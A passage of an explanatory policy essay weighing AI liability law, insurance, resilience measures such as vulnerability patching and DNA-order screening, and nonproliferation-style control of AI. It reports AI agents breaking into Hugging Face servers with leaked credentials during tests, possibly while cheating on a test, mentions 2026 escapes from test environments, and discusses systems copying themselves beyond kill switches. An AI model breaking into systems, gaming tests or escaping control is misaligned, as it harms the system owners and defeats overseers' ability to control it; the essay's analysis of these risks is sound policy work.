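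Both texts would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. According to Dickinson Wright, one major AI provider's updated terms already make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, complains that developers use contracts like these to push liability onto small firms with little ability to test or fix the model.

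National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a House draft of 7 October 2026, as making developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had done it. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. On the first description, the plaintiff would not have to show a flaw in the design. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the developer's liability would depend on whether a person who did the same would have broken the law. This is closer to an employer's liability for employees than to product liability. It would suit Hugging Face much better than product liability does, but it offers little to the patient with the allergy unless a human clerk would have broken the law by leaving the allergy out.

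None of these texts is law. The president can veto any of them, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which is about hacking, is narrower than any of these texts.

Landes reports in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that a New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers "exercised all reasonable care". The bill cleared one committee in October 2026. The clause covers only users, so a bystander injured by someone else's chatbot would need another legal basis for a claim.

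### Autonomy and the chain of causes

Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that this approach will fail as AI systems become more autonomous. Product law assumes that a developer advertised a tool for a purpose and that a user uses it for that purpose. The user is at fault for misusing the tool, and the developer is at fault if it does damage in proper use. Leicht expects some AI agents to go rogue, others to work for many users at once, and others to act on instructions too vague to make them anyone's proxy. He thinks that the more a system decides for itself, the less sense it makes to hold someone else responsible.

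This is weaker than it looks as a claim about causation. A court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and whether it was a foreseeable kind of result. Autonomy makes no difference to the first question, because an AI agent could not have broken into anything if nobody had built or run it. On the second, only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. The common law has long held the keeper of a tiger liable for the harm the tiger does, and the tiger's choices do not excuse the keeper.

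California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, likewise bars autonomy as a standalone defence, though Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* stresses that the law keeps the defences of causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. A company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That argument gets weaker with every published incident, but it would be a good one for an unprecedented failure.

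Sharkey goes further and claims that existing doctrine can handle products that other people modify. She cites *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which a manufacturer sold turbines without asbestos, others added asbestos parts, and the Supreme Court held that the manufacturer could have a duty to warn. She compares this to an image generator that users retrain on child abuse material. The precedent supports her less than she suggests, because the Court was applying maritime law and limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part. An image generator does not require retraining on abuse material. The case supports her argument better where a developer sells a model specifically for other companies to build on.

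Plaintiffs can sometimes prove fault even though neural networks are hard to interpret. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. Cases with several parties are harder. LawAI, a legal think tank, recommends that Congress assign liability to a responsible human or company whenever a model acts without oversight, and adopt joint and several liability. Under both rules, a person harmed by an agent that a hundred people share would still have someone to sue.

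Another objection, which Leicht attributes to the policy writer Dean Ball, is that strict liability encourages caution only if the developer can do something to reduce the risk, and that a developer who can't predict a model's acts in detail may respond by not releasing it at all. This objection is too strong, because narrower permissions, better isolation and slower release all reduce the number of bad acts, even if the developer can't predict each one.

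But Ball and Leicht are right that strict liability can drive a useful product off the market. Suppose a medical chatbot spares its users $100 million of harm a year, causes $10 million of harm to others, and earns its maker $5 million. Society is $90 million better off, before counting the profit, but a maker that paid for all the harm would lose $5 million a year and withdraw the product. The maker would be liable for the harm but get no credit for benefits it can't charge for.

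Leicht overreaches when he concludes that product regulation has no framework for such trade-offs. Risk-utility is one, and the FDA made a similar trade-off when it accepted that IDx-DR would miss one patient in eight. His objection does hold against strict liability for everyday harms. Ball himself does not want to abolish ordinary lawsuits, and his draft statute would preserve the states' common law while putting developers under a uniform national framework. The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability only for catastrophic harm, where the loss of a useful product is easier to accept.

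### Models that belong to no sector

The FDA can judge a retina scanner because its maker says what it is for. A general chatbot's maker can avoid FDA review by never claiming that the chatbot diagnoses anything, although many people will describe their symptoms to it anyway. Even specialised software can reach hospitals without FDA review, as the sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases did.

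If every regulator does act, Leicht expects developers to face many restrictions that nobody has weighed against the benefits in other fields. The same abilities let a model tutor a child and help a criminal, but each regulator or interest group would see only the use in its own field. He also thinks product-by-product review misses harms that build up slowly. If smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app did it, and a regulator who examined each one at launch would have found little wrong.

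Lawsuits can address some of these problems because they are not limited to a particular sector. Sharkey notes that suppliers of components can be liable for defects in them, so a developer whose general model ends up inside a hospital's software cannot simply blame the hospital. A court can also examine how a design worked over years of use, as the Meta jury did. But that verdict came only after well over a decade of social media, and when a harm is gradual and has many causes, often no plaintiff can prove that one company's product caused his share of it. Europe has added rules for general models themselves, alongside the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires for high-risk uses.

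Models that a developer runs only for itself are a bigger gap, because product rules typically apply only once a company markets something. Leicht counts the loss of control over such models among the most worrying risks. The AI LEAD Act may be an exception. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, its definition of a developer includes someone who produces a system for "the person's own personal or commercial use", which on its face could cover a research model that never left the company. It is doubtful that the Act would cover such a model in practice, because its strict-liability claim is for defects present at the time of deployment, and lawyers could dispute whether an internal test is a deployment.

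Negligence law covers careless internal testing, but it does not require the company to tell anyone what it is running. Before an incident, no outsider would know that there was a risk.

### Harm larger than the company

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

**0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.**

If the developer is worth $50 billion, however, it cannot lose more than that, and its own expected cost is

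**0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year.**

The other $950 million falls on everybody else. Suppose the developer could remove the risk by spending $200 million a year. Society would benefit, but the developer would spend $200 million to save itself $50 million. The same is true of any safety measure that would remove the risk at a cost between $50 million and $1 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It arises even when developers act in good faith, and stricter liability does not solve it.

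Strict liability can even slightly weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a cheaper measure would halve the risk of a disaster. Under strict liability, adopting it would save the developer $25 million a year, half of its expected cost. Under negligence, if courts regard the measure as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so it saves the full $50 million. The threat of a negligence suit would therefore justify spending up to twice as much on the measure, provided that courts know what reasonable care is.

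A larger company has better incentives. One worth $1 trillion would bear the full $1 billion in this example, though only a tenth of the expected cost of a $10 trillion disaster. Victims would receive less than these figures suggest, because most of an AI company's value lies in the profits investors expect, and a company that had just caused a catastrophe could expect few. Shareholders would still lose the $50 billion, so they would still be deterred, but much of that value would disappear before victims could be paid.

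### Insurance and near misses

One remedy is to require insurance. If the law made this developer carry $200 billion of cover, a fair premium would be 0.1% of that, or $200 million a year. Adding the developer's own expected loss of $50 million brings its total to a quarter of the expected harm, up from a twentieth without insurance. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer and charge it less if it behaved well.

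The difficulty with an insurance mandate is finding an insurer. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a common pool. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, less than 2% of $1 trillion, even though insurers have decades of operating experience from which to set a price. AI insurers would have no comparable record and might struggle to tell a careful laboratory from a careless one. If they charge both the same premium, the mandate raises money for victims without giving developers any reason to be safer.

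In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, because courts can't collect for a catastrophe after it happens. Punitive damages are awarded in addition to compensation for the victim's actual loss. American courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop this requirement for these near misses. He also supports compulsory insurance and strict liability for the most dangerous AI work.

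In the example, suppose that the developer has a 5% chance each year of a near miss that does $10 million of actual damage. To make it bear the missing $950 million a year, a court would have to add

**$950 million ÷ 0.05 = $19 billion**

to each award. A company worth $50 billion can pay that. Its expected costs would now match the expected harm to society, and it would willingly spend the $200 million on safety. The scheme would work even for human extinction, after which there would be no courts, provided that the near miss came first.

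The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than nine times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional. A $19 billion award for a $10 million loss would be 1,900 times the loss. An award of nine times the loss would be $90 million and would add only $4.5 million a year to the developer's expected costs.

The award also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. A 0.01% chance would justify an award of $1.9 billion, while a 1% chance would justify $190 billion, which the company could not pay. Narayanan and Kapoor reject policies built on such estimates, and a jury could estimate the probability no better than the forecasters they criticise. In the Hugging Face case, the jury would first have to decide what the break-in nearly led to. The award would be modest if the AI agents were merely cheating on a test, but enormous if the break-in was a last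 warning before a catastrophe.

A penalty of this size would also make companies less willing to admit responsibility. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, but a company that expected to pay $19 billion for such a finding might investigate less thoroughly. Near-miss damages would therefore need to come with a duty to report incidents and an even larger penalty for concealing them.

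## Can society be made to withstand harmful uses of AI?

Resilience policy tries to keep services such as hospitals running during a disaster by strengthening the systems an attack would hit. A court can't do this, though it can make a company pay for the damage, up to what the company is worth. Resilience measures work the same way whoever made the AI, which is useful when the attacker is anonymous or runs a model that nobody can recall.

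### Four ways to govern a risky technology

Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, sort ways of governing a new technology by whether each works before or after harm occurs and whether it lets the technology go ahead or holds it back.

| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (a genetically modified flu virus) |
| After harm | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (a self-driving car accident) |

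Risk analysis means estimating a danger from scientific data and reducing it to an acceptable level. It suits a new chemical, which a laboratory can test, but the estimate depends heavily on assumptions. Risk estimates for dioxins and furans can differ 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence. Precaution means holding a technology back until someone shows it is safe, which sacrifices whatever good it would have done in the meantime. Liability compensates victims, but only if they can prove who hurt them. A worker who breathed in carbon nanotubes and fell ill decades later might never find out which company made the nanotubes.

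Aiming for resilience means accepting that some harm will happen. A power grid is more resilient when fewer homes lose electricity in a storm and those that do get it back sooner. The power company has to prepare before the storm, but most of its preparations are used only once something has gone wrong.

Marchant and Stevens chose resilience for AI because they considered the risk from superintelligence too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits. They chose precaution for modified flu viruses because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. Someone who thinks advanced AI is more like the viruses could therefore accept their scheme and still want precaution for AI.

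Narayanan and Kapoor adopt the scheme and also choose resilience. Their objection to rules before release applies to both risk analysis and precaution. They rate liability higher, but causes are difficult to trace, and they worry that lawsuits will discourage useful development. They also want policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their view of AI were wrong.

Their version of resilience is broader than the one in the table. It includes making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights or a sudden jump in what attackers can do. It therefore covers some measures that look much like prevention.

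### The measures, and the ones that could backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor group their proposals into four categories:

1. Protecting the foundations of society that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government.
3. Defences that help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to use AI.
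4. Spreading AI and its oversight more widely, through open model releases, broad access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three categories "no regret" policies, and many of these policies have support from people who fear superintelligence. They admit that spreading AI more widely might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it, and say governments should be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect.

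That safeguard works better for some of these measures than for others. A government can merge its regulators again or stop subsidising access, but it cannot take back an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the warning came after the release, changing the policy would affect only later models.

### Finding bugs faster than people can fix them

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence for resilience, because defenders have already dealt with superhuman tools called fuzzers. A fuzzer feeds a program odd inputs until something breaks, at a scale no human tester could match. Anyone could download one, including criminals, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that defenders still gained from fuzzers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Companies also set up bug bounties, which pay outsiders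 to report flaws, and got better at distributing patches, all without restrictions on access to computers.

AI companies are now trying to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos, the model it had withheld from wide release, so that they could search their own software for flaws. Within about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

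Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives totals of 1,596 reported findings and 97 confirmed patches as of the same date.

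The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. His complaint about the data is fair, but the one about patching is a little early, because maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and many had only just heard about theirs. Anthropic concedes that the low number of patches partly reflects an overloaded system. Businesses fixing their own code did better, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, so paying for their time might do more for security than another bug-finding tool.

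By November the number of patches had become a problem. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities that month, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, noticed that other researchers were independently finding bugs that AI tools had already found. This overlap makes it more dangerous to delay a fix, since an attacker may find the same bug. It also makes each fix more valuable, because the fix is more likely to remove a bug that an attacker would have used.

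Defenders do not need to treat every flaw as urgent. Of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026, only about 200 had been added to the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Federal agencies must patch listed flaws by a deadline, which was three days for one OpenSSH bug. *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another such order, with a deadline of 24 November. Private hospitals and town water plants can consult the list, but the deadlines do not bind them. CISA also adds a flaw only after attackers have used it against someone.

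Most of the new help for defenders has come from companies. Anthropic runs Glasswing and supports a programme that helps open-source maintainers, and OpenAI has a cybersecurity grant scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these efforts important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. From government, they could cite a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks.

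### What a hospital can repair in a few months

How long defenders have to prepare depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because anyone can run an open-weight model without its maker watching. Narayanan and Kapoor say the gap is "at most a few months, not years". It can be wider for a particular skill. In *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, the security firm Hacktron describes its tests of models on a flaw in PHP, a programming language many websites use. The best closed models adapted an attack to a new target within hours, but the open models it tried failed to do so. Hacktron expects that difference to shrink.

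Suppose the gap between a closed model and a comparable one that criminals can run themselves is 120 days. The closed model finds a flaw in hospital software on day 30, and reviewers confirm and report it by day 45. The maintainers take two weeks to fix it, the average Anthropic gives for serious bugs, and release the patch on day 59. A hospital that installs updates every month is safe by day 89 at the latest, a month before the gap closes. One that installs them every quarter may not be safe until day 149, almost a month after the gap closes. If the maintainers need the full 90 days, the patch comes out on day 135, too late for both hospitals.

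Even this is optimistic, because publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one hacking operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. The hospital with quarterly updates is therefore exposed from day 59 to anyone who already has a capable model, and the 120 days protect it only from attackers who have to wait for an open model.

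A hospital can still do a lot in a few months. It can require a second proof of identity at login, separate medical devices from office computers, and practise restoring records from backups. Anthropic recommends basic measures like these because they do not depend on any one patch arriving in time. Replacing equipment is harder. In November, according to Help Net Security, the manufacturer SonicWall told customers to replace one generation of its firewalls immediately. A hospital with no money left in its budget can't do that, and a utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown to work on the computers that run its pumps.

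Two incidents from November 2026 show what these precautions are for. *UNM Health Shuts Clinics and Diverts Patients During Security Incident* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the University of New Mexico's health system diverted ambulances, cancelled appointments and paused care because of a security incident. *Booba Ransomware Attack on Water Plant Reveals Monitoring Blind Spot* (Paganini, 2026) reports that ransomware (software that locks up files until the victim pays) spread from a US water plant into local government systems through a gap between two networks. Closing that gap would have helped whether or not the attackers used AI.

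### Checking orders for DNA

An AI model can help someone design a pathogen, but the person still has to make it. Making it takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on this stage. The most developed measure is DNA-synthesis screening. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or refuse the order.

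For years, screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the US. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. On 5 November the White House issued a new policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. Desktop machines that print DNA must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Institutions that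 break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and firms that do screen have to compete with it. NIST's duties also depend on available funding, and a later administration could revise the whole policy. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap, but neither had become law by mid-November.

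The gap matters because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If a fifth of suppliers did not screen, a criminal choosing at random would have a 20% chance of avoiding the check, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen would avoid it every time. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore also want enough secrecy that a buyer cannot easily tell who screens. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, so American rules alone would leave many suppliers uncovered. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards.

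Controls on other biological materials are patchier. US border agents can seize a suspicious sample but have no standard protocol for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, and officials have found unlicensed laboratories by accident. A separate federal policy of July 2026 restricts funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which includes work that makes viruses more contagious or deadlier. Jones Day (2026) notes that the policy itself states that stopping such research everywhere in the US would take a new law.

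It is unclear how long the need for practical skill will hold attackers back. In a 2025 experiment, chatbots did little to help novices with laboratory work. A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was probably not the only obstacle. Better models may give better advice. The new screening policy takes full effect only in October 2027, eleven months after it was issued. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own estimate, open-weight models should by then have caught up with the best closed models of November 2026.

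### When repair is too slow or impossible

The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect because fuzzers only find flaws, while AI systems have also begun to turn flaws into attacks. Faster patching also doesn't protect victims before a patch exists. Help Net Security reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before the fix came out.

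Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, as early internet worms did, but they argue that defenders eventually gain more than attackers from the same tools. That seems plausible for a large software company, which can test its code with AI before selling it. But a small hospital running old software could wait a long time for that benefit, and an attack in the meantime could kill patients.

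Biology poses a harder problem, because nobody can patch a population after a lethal and contagious virus has spread. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for biology, such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, are meant to stop an attack before it starts. They are sensible, but they restrict access to something dangerous in advance, so in Marchant and Stevens's scheme they are closer to precaution than to resilience. Unlike a restriction on AI, they place the burden on people who buy and sell DNA. According to a summary by the ASU College of Law, where Marchant and Stevens work, the two hold that resilience "cannot and should not replace" risk analysis and precaution entirely.

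A system that resists human control would be even harder to withstand. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the defences are largely the same, since a secure network keeps out a misaligned AI system as well as a criminal. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports them. The AI agents used leaked credentials, so better handling of credentials would have made the break-in harder. But OpenAI could still switch those agents off. Marchant and Stevens likewise rely on kill switches for AI, which would not work on a system that had copied itself somewhere its makers could not reach.

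Using AI for defence also means giving AI systems more access. According to Help Net Security, Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, already lets some customers install security patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This is a reasonable way to save time if the worry is criminals, but someone worried about the AI itself would see a system with unreviewed influence over the software it is supposed to protect.

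Narayanan and Kapoor's more fundamental reply is that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help determine whether it is. They would fund that research and keep AI systems' permissions narrow in the meantime. Their reply is a reason to learn more before imposing burdensome restrictions, but it does not show that resilience would work against a catastrophically misaligned system if one appeared.

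### Why governments underinvest

Governments have done surprisingly little to build resilience, given that it helps under so many assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the way American government works. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and local authorities to carry out the resulting measures. Decades of added procedures and veto points have made that difficult. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, since the president can attempt it alone, and it feels fair because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk.

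The DNA policy fits this account. The White House issued it 15 months after the deadline in the president's own executive order, and it applies only where federal research money is involved. But the account also raises a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation. If the US government is bad at the work that resilience requires, a plan that depends on it may fail. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments will need to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, for AI and for later technologies. They also accept that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run. Project Glasswing depended on such a restriction, because its partners had a head start only while Anthropic kept Mythos from everyone else.

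## Can AI be kept in few hands, as nuclear weapons have been?

Anthropic gave defenders a head start of a few months by keeping Mythos from the public. Governments have kept nuclear weapons in few hands for more than half a century, and many people who worry about AI want to restrict it the same way.

### How the nuclear regime works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep theirs but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire one. In exchange, members that accept inspections can get help with civilian nuclear technology, according to a booklet from the US Department of Energy.

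The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. A state without nuclear weapons declares what nuclear material it has, and the agency checks that the declaration is correct and complete, according to a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association. Inspectors measure the material and seal containers so they can tell later whether anyone has opened them. They made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. A core group of about 275 inspectors does this work.

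So few people can do the job because the material needed for a bomb is scarce. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most power stations use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235. Extracting that much takes a large enrichment plant and, even with no waste, three and a half tonnes of natural uranium. The alternative is plutonium, which comes from reactors.

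Countries that export nuclear technology also restrict what they sell. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which equipment and materials to restrict.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made restraint easier by letting each country check on its neighbours, but it was not the only reason for restraint, since countries such as Germany and Japan could also rely on American protection.

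The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also failed in some cases. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. Routine inspections reach only "strategic points" through which the IAEA expects material to flow, but many states have since accepted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

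The states with nuclear weapons have not disarmed either. They held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). In May 2026, a conference of the treaty's 191 parties ended without agreement for the third time in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran. However, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds continuing divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the three parts of the treaty's bargain.

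### Uranium and model weights

Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to enriched uranium. The US has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a Korea Times article by Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a diplomacy forum on AI safety. The US and China could therefore restrict most of that capacity if they agreed.

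Whether that would be enough depends on what governments want to prevent. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A frontier target involves watching or limiting the most advanced models of the day, which need enormous numbers of chips. A fixed-capability target involves keeping a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, away from criminals for good. The second aim is much harder, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling.

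Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two thirds every year. After n years the cost is

**$1 billion ÷ 3ⁿ,**

which is about $37 million after three years and $1.4 million after six. A regulator that started with a handful of companies would eventually have to watch thousands of businesses and universities. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

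Large data centres are easy to find because they can draw as much electricity as a city, while some secret enrichment plants have been harder to spot. But inspectors can learn little about what chips are computing by looking at them, whereas they can sample uranium to measure its enrichment. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to records or special hardware to tell the difference.

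The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest when it comes to copying. If someone steals 10 kg of uranium, the store holds 10 kg less, which a careful inspector can notice, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't tell whether a model has leaked by checking the original, as they can by weighing uranium.

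The civilian half of the bargain would also be harder to reproduce. Power stations can run on fuel that is far too weak for a bomb, but a model that writes good software may also be able to find ways to break into it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) object in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limits on which systems people build and how they spread impede beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The obvious compromise is to let other countries use a model over the internet while its owner keeps the weights. Those countries would have to trust that their access will last, and the US order that cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 gives them a reason to doubt it.

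Finally, governments do not agree on the danger. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian report on an analysis in Foreign Affairs, points out that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. The escapes from test environments in 2026 were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage. It is unclear how much such a disaster would help. The NPT took effect a quarter of a century after the bombing of Hiroshima, and a 1946 American plan to put dangerous nuclear work under international control failed when the Soviet Union rejected it.

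Miailhe prefers the example of the ozone layer. In 1985, governments signed a convention that set no binding limits, only common definitions and a forum for comparing data. Seven weeks later, researchers published their discovery of the ozone hole, and within about two years governments had agreed on a binding treaty. This suggests that governments can act quickly, but the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had substitutes, and no government expected them to decide who would dominate the next century.

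### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, often cites the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI, according to Digi24. In September 2026, 22 signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission, proposed in a joint document exploring an international body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. The signatories rejected a slowdown, and the US, China, Britain, France and Italy had not signed, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026). The same month, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) cited nuclear weapons as a precedent for governing AI in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. A candidate for UN secretary-general also called that month for AI to be regulated in a similar way to nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate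 for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

An AI agency modelled closely on the IAEA would focus its inspections on the wrong countries, those with few chips, and would see only what the US and China chose to show it. The IAEA applies its full safeguards to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors under voluntary agreements, and only to what the IAEA calls "selected facilities". The AI agency also couldn't count on enforcement, because cases of nuclear cheating go to the UN Security Council, where the US and China both have a veto.

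The IAEA's experience with states that hold very little nuclear material is also a warning. These states can sign a protocol that suspends many of the inspection rules. The agency decided in 2005 that the original version was too lax, but some states still use it, and the IAEA can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion about them. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* adds that this weakens the agency's ability to find undeclared material. An AI agency would presumably exempt small computing clusters too. As training gets cheaper, it would have to revise the exemption every year or two, and each member could delay the change.

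Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI equivalent of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). That is an argument against an agency meant to stop the spread. An agency that compares tests and collects incident reports would need only common definitions, access to the leading developers, and governments willing to listen. Miailhe says nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but with no common benchmark, so this kind of agency would have useful work to do. He would start with voluntary measures and add binding rules and an enforcement body later. The IAEA opened in 1957, well before the NPT made safeguards compulsory for most countries.

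### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, borrows more from the Cold War. Its strategy is for states to deter one another from seizing control through AI, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and compete by using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

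The deterrence part is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that nuclear rivals threaten. If one state aggressively tries to dominate through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project with cyberattacks, or with strikes on data centres if necessary. The three authors think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the relationship between the great powers.

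For the threat to work, a rival has to see the project in time and believe that attacking is better than waiting. Put crudely, it has reason to attack if

**s × L > r × W,**

where s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, L is what the rival would lose if the project succeeded, r is the chance that sabotage starts a war, and W is the cost of that war. A cyberattack keeps r low. But a state that expects sabotage will harden its data centres, and s then falls for everything except missiles, which make war far more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this a "dangerously unstable situation". The paper still considers deterrence promising, partly because both sides would have to slow down, but expects it to delay advanced AI rather than stop it permanently.

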